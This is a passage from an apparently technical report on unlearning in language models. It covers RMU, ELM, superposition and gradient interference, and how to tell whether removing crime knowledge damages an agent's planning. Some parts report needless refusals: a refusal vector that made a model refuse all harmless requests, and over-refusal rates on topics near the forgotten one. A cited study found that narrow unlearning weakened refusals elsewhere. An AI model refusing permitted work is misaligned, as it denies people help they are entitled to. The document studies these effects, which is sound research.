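The methods so far act on the words a model produces. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations partway through the network, and leaves the later layers to make what they can of them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Written token by token, as Atil and colleagues do, the loss is

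$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\big\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\big\rVert^2$$

In this formula, *x* is a text and *t* is a token in it. $h_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations for that token at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $h_0(t)$ is the same list in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector *u* is a random vector of length 1, chosen once before training. The number *c* sets how far along *u* the target lies, and α sets how strongly training keeps activations on the retain texts close to their original values. The double bars with a small 2 mean squared distance.

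Li and colleagues found that they needed to update only the chosen layer and the two before it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, by Dang, Pham and colleagues, uses layer 7 of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, so only weights in layers 5 to 7 change.

The thief's sentence can serve as an example again, simplified so that each token has two activations instead of thousands. If *u* is (0.8, 0.6) and *c* is 5, the target is (4, 3). If "left" starts at (1, −1) and "cash" at (−1, 3), each is at a squared distance of 25 from the target.

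If training could move the activations directly, one step with a step size of 0.1 would take "left" to (1.6, −0.2) and "cash" to (0, 3), reducing both squared distances to 16. It would also move the two words closer together. After many steps, every word in the sentence would be almost exactly at (4, 3). The later layers would then receive nearly the same input whatever the sentence was about, and could no longer compute who left or what the thief took.

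Suppose that "left" also occurs in a retain text, an encyclopedia entry about a general who left Rome, and that its activations there drift from (1.2, −0.9) to (1.5, −0.5). The squared distance is only 0.25, but with α at 1,200, a typical value, the drift adds 300 to the loss. Training therefore strongly favors keeping these activations close to their original values.

After RMU, a model asked about the forgotten subject gives wrong or nonsensical answers. Dang and colleagues attribute this to largely random scores for the next word, which they derive by assuming that the activations are all near the target. In their measurements, the highest score at each word was usually lower after unlearning, which fits this explanation. They also found that *c* has to be larger in deeper layers. If the activations are already longer than *c*, the forget loss does not converge, so a fixed *c* works poorly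 in the middle and later layers.

Another version of the method by Li and colleagues, called CUT, replaces the random direction, which carries no information about ignorance, with one meant to represent it. CUT computes the activations for "You are a novice at" followed by a keyword such as "bioterrorism", subtracts those for "You are an expert at" the same keyword, and shifts the activations on the text to be forgotten by a multiple of the difference. Each word has its own target because the shift starts from that word's original activations.

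### Erasure of Language Memory

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) applies the contrast between novice and expert to the model's output. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier methods disrupt a model without setting a target for what it should do instead. ELM takes its target from the original model, which can already imitate both someone who knows a subject and someone who doesn't.

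For every forget text, the software runs the original model three times: on the text alone, on the text after a sentence saying that an expert wrote it, and on the text after a sentence saying that a novice did. It combines the three sets of probabilities into a target for each next token:

$$P^{\mathrm{erased}}(k) \propto q(k)\left(\frac{q_{\mathrm{novice}}(k)}{q_{\mathrm{expert}}(k)}\right)^{\eta}$$

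Here *k* is any token that could come next. The original model gives it the probability $q(k)$ after the text alone, $q_{\mathrm{novice}}(k)$ when the novice sentence comes first, and $q_{\mathrm{expert}}(k)$ when the expert sentence does. The sign ∝ means the software rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula raises the probability of tokens that the novice sentence makes more likely and lowers the probability of tokens typical of an expert, and η sets the size of these changes.

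The full loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{erase}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fluency}}$$

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the relative importance of the three parts. Each part is a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the new model's probabilities match a target.

- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{erase}}$ compares the new model with $P^{\mathrm{erased}}$ on the forget texts.
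- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ compares it with the original model on the retain texts.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fluency}}$ compares it with $P^{\mathrm{erased}}$ on passages that the software generates from that target, so that the model practises writing readable text about the erased subject.

Training leaves the original weights frozen and changes only low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights whose output the network adds to that of the original weights. Gandikota and colleagues put the adapters in layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr. When they let the method change those layers freely, it damaged general knowledge much more.

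A smaller model treated with ELM often changes the subject when someone asks about the erased topic. This is partly by design, because the fluency training includes a sentence that calls the topic harmful and suggests something more fun. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, wrote readable text when trained without the fluency term.

Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500. At that value, if a word is just 1% less likely after the novice sentence than after the expert one, its probability in the target falls by a factor of about 150 relative to a word that is equally likely after both. Tiny differences in tone can therefore determine which words remain likely. They suspect that their adjustment is sometimes too aggressive, since the text can be fluent without making much sense.

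Imitating a novice is a reasonable target for virology, where novices mainly lack facts. But a novice burglar also plans badly, and may arrive while the owner is home. Using ELM on burglary would therefore train the model to imitate poor timing and foresight, at least in texts about burglary.

### Skills that appear in neither set

All these losses are averages over examples. Two models that behave identically on every example in both sets get the same loss, even if only one can still work out how long its food will last. (For RMU, they need only have the same activations at the chosen layer.) Training therefore doesn't directly protect a skill that is absent from the retain set, however large λ or α is.

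Planning may still be protected indirectly. If a model uses the same activations to read about a general's campaign and to plan a shopping trip, keeping them steady for the reading will also help the planning. Changing few weights also limits the damage, but can't rule it out, because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones. Xu and colleagues' general formula includes an optional penalty for moving away from the original model. When applied to the weights, this penalty discourages changes to all of them, but it doesn't specifically protect those that planning needs.

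An experiment by Gandikota and colleagues shows how much the retain set matters. When they removed ELM's retain term, Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing. With the term, it was 56.6%, close to the original model's 58.5%. MMLU mostly tests textbook knowledge, so we can't infer from either score how well the model still plans.

Adding lawful plans to the retain set might help preserve planning, but it could also teach the model the harmful concept again. Li and colleagues found this problem when they collected harmless biology and computing texts to retain. The model relearned hazardous material from texts too close to the forget set, so general Wikipedia articles worked better. They accept that their method therefore can't precisely separate what to remove from what to keep. The same problem could arise with lawful plans because a lawful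 search for food resembles a theft at least as closely as harmless virology resembles the hazardous kind.

The choice of which weights to change matters for similar reasons. According to *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), most methods for erasing concepts work on the middle of the network and neglect token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. Knowledge left in the embeddings may lead to harsher changes elsewhere. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations regardless of which features they carry. Its method is one of several newer ones that aim to be more selective.

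### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

The methods above mostly target knowledge. Atil and colleagues argue that changing a disposition, such as a tendency to use toxic language, requires a different loss, because RMU's loss barely reduced toxicity in the tests mentioned earlier.

A variant of RMU for removing dangerous knowledge keeps the random target but measures distance by comparing only the directions of two activation vectors, ignoring their lengths. It also adjusts α during training, because the best value varied widely between models. It gave the best balance between forgetting dangerous knowledge and retaining general knowledge on three of the four models tested, but failed on the fourth, Llama 3.1.

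For toxic language they first trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to tell toxic from harmless text by its activations. Each classifier yields a direction $v_i$ along which toxic text stands out at layer *i*. The forget loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_F=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\sum_{i\in I}\big(h^i_\theta(x)\cdot v_i\big)^2$$

where *I* is the set of chosen layers and $h^i_\theta(x)$ is the list of activations at layer *i* for the last token of the toxic text *x*. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives zero when the activations have no component in the toxic direction. Atil and colleagues used nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network, because the toxic direction changed considerably from layer to layer.

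This loss requires a much smaller change than RMU's. It removes one component of the activations at each layer and doesn't penalise the model for keeping the rest the same, whereas RMU replaces the whole list. If researchers could find a comparable direction for the intention to steal, a loss of this kind might leave the representations of timing and foresight in the same sentence unchanged. However, such a direction may not exist for something as complex as theft.

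The comparison is also weaker evidence for separate losses than it appears. The toxicity loss acts at nine layers and RMU's at one, so part of the toxicity loss's advantage may come from the number of layers. In Atil and colleagues' own tests on Llama, applying the toxicity loss to only one or two layers usually left toxicity close to its starting level, which supports this explanation.

Their case rests partly on an older study of how preference training reduces toxicity. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) located sets of weights in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, that make toxic words more likely when active. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic weights. Small changes across the network had altered the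 activations so that they triggered those weights less often. Because the training had not erased the toxic weights, Lee and colleagues could easily reactivate them.

NPO is derived from DPO, so it might work the same way, although Lee and colleagues didn't test it. A bypass is a form of suppression, and someone could later undo it, which makes it a poor way to keep bomb-making out of a model. For the resident of the simulated town, it could be the better outcome. If training only steers the model away from stealing, the weights it uses to find resources and order steps may stay almost unchanged.

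## Why removing one concept can damage another

Concepts in a neural network usually share weights and activations. The network has more concepts to represent than separate places to store them, and it uses the same components for many tasks.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "someone is hiding". In the usual picture, a layer's activations are coordinates in a space, and each feature has its own direction there. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposing directions. Features at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a layer with 4,096 activations has room for only 4,096 such directions, and a language model needs many more features than that.

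Elhage and colleagues described how networks get around this limit in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two activations and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the networks stored all five, with directions spread out like the points of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it makes the features overlap somewhat.

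The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. When one feature is present, the network's reading is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The network can remove the false signals by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting anything negative to zero, which leaves 0.69 for the true feature. But if two features that aren't neighbours are present together, each has a reading of only 0.19, and the same subtraction sets both to zero.

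*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that superposition suits rare features, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others. Removing a concept such as burglary may therefore do less damage to planning, because models order steps often and seldom process anything about burglary. Random directions also overlap little in large models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) gives the expected squared overlap between a random direction and any fixed one as 1/*d* in a space of *d* dimensions, so a typical accidental cosine in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.016.

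Real concepts overlap more than this. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared 1,036 concept directions and found a median cosine of 0.163 between the direction for warmth versus coldness and the others, about ten times what chance would give with 4,096 dimensions. The directions were still distinct, since in all three models each one differed from its nearest neighbour by more than twice its estimated error.

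Much of the overlap is probably useful to the model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where features share dimensions for lack of room, from structural interference, where they share dimensions because they are related in the data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that when features tend to occur together, small networks arrange them so that the overlap helps reconstruct them. Related concepts in language models also seem to line up to share information, according to *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026). Watching for an owner to leave and watching for an owner to return are related in this way, so their overlap could be well above chance.

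A unit can respond to several concepts even when their directions don't overlap. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that directions at right angles can run diagonally across the same units. Deleting those units would then damage both concepts, even though removing only one concept's direction could leave the other intact.

### Tasks that use the same components

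Different tasks also share weights. A circuit is the set of components that a model uses for a task. These components include attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and MLP blocks, which are made up of ordinary units. Some heads are useful for almost every task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives the example of induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text and contribute to many tasks in ways that aren't obvious.

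*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined three attention heads that different tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. The other two picked out whichever words mattered for the task at hand. A head like that would be as useful for planning a burglary as for planning an errand, and this kind of reuse may help models handle new situations.

Sharing a component is a weaker form of overlap than sharing a feature, because two tasks can rely on different features within the same MLP block. A method that changes individual weights might then affect only one of the tasks.

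### What a step of gradient ascent does to retained text

A short calculation shows when forgetting one thing damages another. Let $L_F$ and $L_R$ be the ordinary prediction losses on the forget and retain sets, which are low when the model predicts the text well, and let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be their gradients. Gradient ascent moves the weights from θ to $\theta + s\,g_F$, where *s* is the step size. For a small move, the change in any loss is approximately its gradient times the move, multiplied entry by entry and added up. Therefore

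$$L_R(\theta+s\,g_F)-L_R(\theta)\;\approx\; s\,(g_F\cdot g_R)$$

By the same rule, the forget loss rises by about $s\lVert g_F\rVert^2$.

Suppose a model has two weights. The first matters only for predicting theft, and the second matters for ordering the steps of any plan. Let $g_F$ be (3, 1) and $g_R$ be (0, 2), which gives a dot product of 2. With a step size of 0.01, the forget loss rises by 0.10 and the retain loss by 0.02. The retain loss rises only because the step changes the second weight. If $g_R$ were (0, −2), the same step would lower the retain loss by 0.02.

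Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, derived the same formula and used it to study forget sets that don't match what a model knows. They trained a model on facts about invented authors and then applied gradient ascent. After 60 steps, the model's average probability for correct answers about other authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658. When the forget set also contained facts the model had never seen, the average fell to 0.412. The model had nothing specific to forget about the unseen facts, and their gradients had much larger dot products with the retain gradient than those of the facts it had learned.

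Unlearning crime could also damage planning, because the forget set would probably contain many plans that the model has never seen. Lowering the probability of those plans would presumably weaken the model's general ability to write a plausible plan.

The formula covers a single small step. The gradients change as the weights move, and most training software rescales the step for each weight separately. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, therefore measured the dot products throughout about 60 steps on Llama-2-7B. Under plain gradient ascent, the harm to other text was similar in size to the intended forgetting and changed in the same way over time. The harm was greatest in the early layers. They got a much better balance between forgetting and harm with weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each word's gradient by a power of the word's current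 probability, so that words the model has already forgotten contribute little to further changes.

### How much the retain term can repair

The calculation above also omits the retain term. With a retain weight of λ, the step becomes $s(g_F-\lambda g_R)$, and the retain loss changes by about

$$s\,(g_F\cdot g_R-\lambda\lVert g_R\rVert^2)$$

In the example with two weights, λ = 0.5 cancels the damage completely. The forget loss rises by 0.09, compared with 0.10 without the repair, so the unlearning is only slightly weaker.

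Planning may benefit less from the retain term. The loss on lawful plans that are absent from the retain set, whose gradient is $g_P$, changes by about $s\,(g_F\cdot g_P-\lambda\,g_R\cdot g_P)$. The retain term lowers this loss only to the extent that $g_R$ and $g_P$ point the same way.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out when even the best possible step must do damage. Let *q* be the amount of forgetting required in one step, as a share of the most that a step of that length could achieve. In terms of the cosine between the forget and retain gradients, their condition says that damage is unavoidable exactly when

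$$\cos(g_F,g_R)>\sqrt{1-q^2}$$

If the developer requires 60% of the possible forgetting, the threshold is 0.8. If the developer requires only 10%, the threshold is 0.995. A method that takes small steps can therefore avoid damage unless the gradients are almost parallel.

Gradients can be almost parallel. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports cosines of 0.990 and 0.999 in two types of network before grokking, when they had fitted their training data but did not yet generalise well. At a cosine of 0.999, damage becomes unavoidable once *q* exceeds about 4.5%. After grokking, the gradients were closer to perpendicular and unlearning was more selective. The angle between the gradients therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on the two topics.

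Chen, Niu and colleagues' condition also concerns only the average loss on the retain set, which can hide uneven damage.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, studied this unevenness in models simple enough to solve exactly. In a linear model, gradient ascent on one example shifts the prediction for a second example in proportion to the overlap between their features. The shift can raise or lower the error on any one example. These effects nearly cancel on average, but the squared error still exceeds that of a retrained model by an amount that grows with the square of the overlap. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *PreUnlearn* report a similar pattern in larger networks, with more damage to material closer to the forget set.

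Dolgova and Stich also analysed repair for an unlearning method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. They proved that training to convergence on the whole retain set can restore the model's performance on every example in that set. The model can still be wrong on a new example, and the size of the error depends on the part of the example that lies along the forgotten directions. By analogy, a retain set that includes a plan for visiting a food bank may protect that plan without protecting a similar plan for finding a doctor.

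### What projecting out a direction removes

Some methods, such as the toxicity loss of Atil and colleagues, remove a direction from the activations. If *v* is a direction of length 1 and *h* is a list of activations, projecting out *v* gives

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose *h* comes from a harmless text, has length 1 and has a cosine of *c* with *v*. Then $h\cdot v=c$, and the squared length after the projection is

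$$\lVert h'\rVert^2=1-2c^2+c^2=1-c^2$$

The harmless activation loses a share $c^2$ of its squared length. That share is 4% when *c* is 0.2 and 49% when *c* is 0.7. It is under 3% when *c* is 0.163, the median cosine in *From Stories to Features*.

Removing one direction with a typical overlap therefore does little damage, but removing the concept of crime may require removing many directions. If 20 directions are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of 0.2 with the same harmless activation, removing all of them would take away 80% of that activation's squared length.

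However, removing 4% of the squared length doesn't necessarily remove 4% of the ability, because that 4% might contain everything that later layers use to tell "before" from "after", or nothing they use. Most language models also rescale activations between layers, which restores their length but not the missing component. If a method trains the weights with a retain term, the network may learn to encode the lost information in another direction. The formula doesn't describe RMU, which replaces the whole list of activations.

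The effect of removing a direction depends on which direction is chosen. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, projecting out a concept's direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while projecting out random directions had only the tiny effect expected by chance. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier studies that found signs that concept removal also loses useful information. It notes that some methods kept more of this information only by giving up the guarantee that no linear classifier could still detect the concept.

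### A controlled test of entanglement

Both calculations suggest that unlearning causes more collateral damage when concepts are entangled. Earlier studies tested this indirectly, by changing the data or the unlearning method while using the same model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept the data and methods fixed and varied the model.

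The researchers trained six language models on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Each model had 254 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The forget set was every article classified as biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers used articles on three adjacent topics (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) only to measure damage. All other articles formed the retain set.

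To vary the entanglement, the researchers used selective gradient masking, a training method that confines a subject to a small part of the network. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. During masked training, biology articles could change only these parts. The model also had to process a random tenth of the other articles with the reserved parts switched off. The first model had no masked training, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their training steps, or for all of them.

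As masking increased, the models' activations on biology moved further from their activations on the other topics, by all three statistical measures of distance. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models formed two groups. The retained and adjacent topics also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

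- weighted gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on the retain set
- weight divergence regularisation, which trains on the retain set while rewarding the model for moving its weights away from their original values
- RMU

They tried four to six settings of each method and ran each setting five times. Each model served as its own baseline because the six had different losses before unlearning. They compared the models at the point where the forget loss had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The table compares damage in the least entangled models and the most entangled one.

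| Method | Damage to retained topics | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Lower on average, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The result for weighted gradient ascent is the clearest, and it holds for topics that the retain set didn't protect. The RMU result is less clear. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained topics as weight divergence regularisation, so a fourfold difference in that damage is small in absolute terms. The model with 20% masking also did as well as the least entangled ones. Wybitul and colleagues think the differences on adjacent topics may have been too small to detect.

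They acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, because altering the training procedure may have changed other properties too. For example, masking put biology into a small, fixed part of each network, which might have made it easier to remove even if the overlap had stayed the same. They also trained only one model at each level of masking, and the five repetitions covered only the unlearning. Even so, this is much better evidence than a correlation across topics, because the same articles and methods caused different amounts of damage in different models.

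### Damage with no obvious link to the target

Two studies suggest that developers would miss some of the damage if they tried to predict it by listing topics that resemble crime.

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on news articles and emails from the energy company Enron, then made it forget some of the private details in the emails. The model also forgot private details that weren't targeted. Before unlearning, it correctly answered 14.5% of direct questions about private details. After unlearning a fifth of the records by gradient ascent, it correctly answered 0.49% of the questions about those records and 0.43% of the questions about the rest.

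The unrequested forgetting didn't follow the network of who had emailed whom. A person's importance in that network had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how much the model forgot about them. Similarity between activations predicted the forgetting weakly, with a correlation of at most 0.36. Similarity between gradients predicted it better, with correlations of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO.

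There is a simple mathematical reason why gradients might predict better. For one token and one layer of weights, the gradient combines the activations *h* entering the layer with an error signal *e*, which describes how a change in the layer's output would affect the loss. For two examples *a* and *b*, the dot product of their gradients is

$$g_a\cdot g_b=(h_a\cdot h_b)(e_a\cdot e_b)$$

Overlapping activations therefore matter only if the error signals overlap too. Both could easily overlap between descriptions of a theft and an errand at words such as "until" and "then", where the contexts and correct continuations are similar.

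However, all the questions about Enron had nearly the same form, so the model may partly have become less likely to answer that kind of question. A little fine-tuning brought back more than half of the answers in both groups, so even the answers the model was not meant to forget may have been mostly suppressed rather than erased.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, studied names and terms, including brands, medical concepts and demographic groups. They found pairs with nearly identical activations in at least one layer, used unlearning to remove one member of each pair from Llama and Qwen models, and tested the models on the other. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Scores for the members that were not targeted fell by 0.331 on average, compared with 0.052 when the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen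 entities instead.

Few of the pairs had similar names, and their average spelling overlap was only 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their meanings were moderately similar, at 0.657, so it would be too strong to call them unrelated. The random comparison matched the number of entities but not how thoroughly the models forgot them, which could account for part of the difference.

These pairs were extreme cases that the researchers had searched for. An ordinary request would probably cause a loss closer to the small one seen after random removals. But crime covers a lot of material, and a larger forget set is more likely to contain something that overlaps strongly with something worth keeping.

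### Side effects of the target vector

With representation misdirection, the damage also depends on the direction in which the method shifts the activations. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with vectors that represent particular concepts. They removed hazardous biology and computing knowledge by adding a concept vector to the activations on the forget set, and used encyclopedia text as the retain set.

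The vectors changed the models' behaviour on quite different subjects. With a vector for truthfulness, Mistral-7B's scores on open-ended questions that test for common falsehoods rose by 12.7 points on average. With a vector for positive sentiment, Zephyr correctly labelled 43.9% of negative film reviews, down from 82.5%. With a vector related to refusal, Llama-3-8B refused all harmless requests, up from 3.8%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, so a developer who checked nothing else would have thought the model was fine.

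The model got worse at mathematics when the researchers projected a vector out of its activations instead of adding it. Qwen2.5-7B originally solved 81.8% of a set of school mathematics problems when the prompt included five worked examples. The researchers found a direction that distinguished prompts with worked examples from prompts without them, and trained the model to remove that direction from its activations on the forget set, which contained hazardous texts about biology and computing. Its score on the mathematics problems then fell to 1.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 71.8% to 57.1%.

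This result comes closest to the worry about planning, because the model lost a multi-step skill that wasn't the target. But Dang, Nguyen and colleagues chose the direction because it was connected with that skill. They tested a random direction only on prompts without worked examples, so the drop has no exact control.

Unlearning with a random vector usually had little effect, as theory predicts. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has at least a 98.8% chance of having a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05 with any given concept. But after unlearning with one random vector, Mistral-7B gave neither of the two permitted answers to 93.2% of positive reviews.

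Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that weakening a model's refusals in one domain can also weaken them in others.

### From knowledge to planning

None of these experiments measured long-horizon planning or survival reasoning, so we have to make several inferences to conclude from them that unlearning theft would damage either one.

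A model's representations of theft and of getting supplies lawfully may overlap, since the two tasks share most of their steps. The cosines and dot products above come from other concepts, so they don't test this directly. Researchers could test it without unlearning anything by writing matched pairs of criminal and lawful plans and comparing the gradients they produce. A large dot product between the gradients at the words that order the steps would be direct evidence that unlearning theft could damage lawful planning.

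It is also an inference that skills respond to unlearning as knowledge does. Wybitul and colleagues measured how well models predicted encyclopedia articles, while the studies of Enron and of overlapping entities tested recall. Planning could be harder to damage than knowledge, because models learn it from so many kinds of text that they may have several ways of doing it, and almost any retain set will exercise part of it. It could also be easier to damage, because a general skill is related to more concepts than a single fact is, and unlearning a forget set of criminal plans would train the model against ordering steps in nearly every example.

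Finally, planning may get much worse even when the retain loss rises only slightly, because the loss averages over every word and most words in a plan are easy to predict. For example, a resident that plans to recharge after its energy runs out, instead of before, will die, even though its plan differs from a correct one by a single word.

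## How collateral loss is diagnosed

Suppose a developer makes a resident of the simulated town unlearn crime, and a few days later it runs out of energy and dies without pitching for a grant. At least five faults would have the same result, so the death alone doesn't show that unlearning destroyed the resident's ability to plan.

### Five explanations for one failure

| Explanation | What would distinguish it from the others |
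|---|---|
| The skill is gone | The agent fails however the tester words the task, and learns to plan again no faster than a model that never could |
| The skill is suppressed | The agent fails however the tester words the task, but a little training on harmless plans restores the skill, even for kinds of plan that the training left out |
| The agent refuses or avoids the topic | It declines or changes the subject, and succeeds once nothing in the wording suggests crime |
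| Its output has degraded in general | It also gets worse at tasks that need no planning, and unlearning an unrelated concept does similar harm |
| Its disposition has changed | It can write a sound plan and name the next step, but doesn't take that step |

Several of these can be true at once, and one can hide another. For example, if an agent refuses a task, a tester can't tell whether it could have planned it, so the tester has to deal with refusals before judging the agent's planning.

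An apparent loss may also come from an error in the testing software. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) describes an error in how a program fed prompts to GPT-2. The error made a model that had learned a whole set of facts appear to have learned only about a third of them. Tests of agents use much more software, so such errors can occur in more places.

### Comparison with a model that never learned

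By the standard of Yoon and colleagues, the unlearned resident's failure counts as damage if a retain-only resident would have recharged in time.

This comparison needs more than one retain-only model. Kaleem trained three on the same data and used the differences between them to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made all of them unlearn the same dataset. The effect on school mathematics varied by more than 20% between orders. They also proved that two simple linear models trained on the same data in different orders move apart exponentially as gradient ascent continues, so they can't both end up close to the same retain-only model.

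Neither result covers unlearning methods with a retain term. Still, a drop in planning performance could partly reflect when crime stories appeared in a model's training, so a careful test would include models with different training histories.

### Specific and general damage

Researchers can measure how much damage is specific to concepts closely related to the target by comparing them with unrelated ones. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* for 13 methods of unlearning a concept in image generators. After removing horses, for example, they asked for pictures of donkeys and of unrelated things.

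STEREO, an aggressive method, preserved 71% of the original performance on unrelated concepts but only 18% on neighbours, averaged over five targets. About 29 of the 82 points that neighbours lost therefore look like general decline, and the other 53 like specific damage. CPE, a method designed to protect other concepts, barely affected unrelated concepts, but neighbours still lost 28 points.

A similar comparison for planning needs criminal plans, lawful plans with the same number of steps and similar deadlines, and tasks that require no planning. *ConceptGuard* already pairs harmful and benign uses of a concept, but these are not plans for an agent to carry out.

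Planning may be more fragile than grammar or arithmetic, in which case unlearning anything would hurt it more. Comparing tasks therefore isn't enough, and researchers also need a control. They can make another copy of the original model unlearn something unrelated, such as volcanoes, by an equal amount and measure how much its planning declines.

Unlearning methods can be matched in several ways before they are compared. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares them at equal usefulness on retained material, equal shares of weights removed, and equal total change in the weights. For planning, it makes sense to match the degree of forgetting and the size of the weight change. Matching the models on how well they still plan would remove the difference the test is meant to detect.

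Kaleem compares models at the earliest point in training where they meet three conditions:

- They answer at most 15% of the forget questions correctly.
- They keep at least 80% of their accuracy on the retain set.
- Their perplexity on ordinary text is at most 1.2 times the original. (Perplexity measures uncertainty: at a perplexity of 10, a model is as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones.)

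Some methods never reach such a point. In both models Kaleem tested, gradient ascent with a retain term did not make the model forget enough before perplexity passed its limit.

Kaleem also tested the models on invented people that none of the models had learned about, which helps to separate general from specific damage. In one GPT-2 run with NPO, the log-probability of the forgotten answers was 23.7 units lower than in a retain-only model. For the untaught people the gap was 15.9 units, so about two thirds of the effect was general. In a run on a larger Qwen model, less than a third of the effect was general.

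Varying the strength of unlearning gives further evidence of collateral loss. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested four learning rates, which set the size of each training step, with the highest twice the lowest. Under plain gradient ascent, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 65.4% at the lowest rate and 58.2% at the highest. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 54.0% and 49.5%, so most of the collateral loss occurred even at the lowest rate. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, enlarging the forget set from 5% to 20% of the data improved forgetting but also increased collateral loss.

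If crime and planning share representations, planning ability should start to fall as soon as the model begins to forget crime, and fall further than under the control. If planning ability doesn't fall until the model's ordinary prose breaks down, general decline is the more likely explanation.

### Needless refusals

Some refusals are easy to count because the model says it can't help, but others are harder to spot. For example, models treated with ELM often change the subject instead.

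*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports how often a model trained to answer "No idea" on forgotten topics needlessly refused questions on neighbouring ones. The test used 400 questions, each in ten wordings. The model refused only 3.4% of the 4,000 prompts, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. An average over all lawful tasks could likewise hide frequent refusals on the tasks that most resemble crime, such as finding out when a neighbour will be away.

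Forced-choice questions can reveal knowledge behind a refusal. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) uses them because a model that no longer gives the right answer may be making up answers, or refusing even though it still has the knowledge. A tester could show the resident four plans and ask which would keep it alive until Friday. But recognising a good plan is easier than writing one, so a correct choice shows only that the resident has kept part of the skill.

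### Planning without acting

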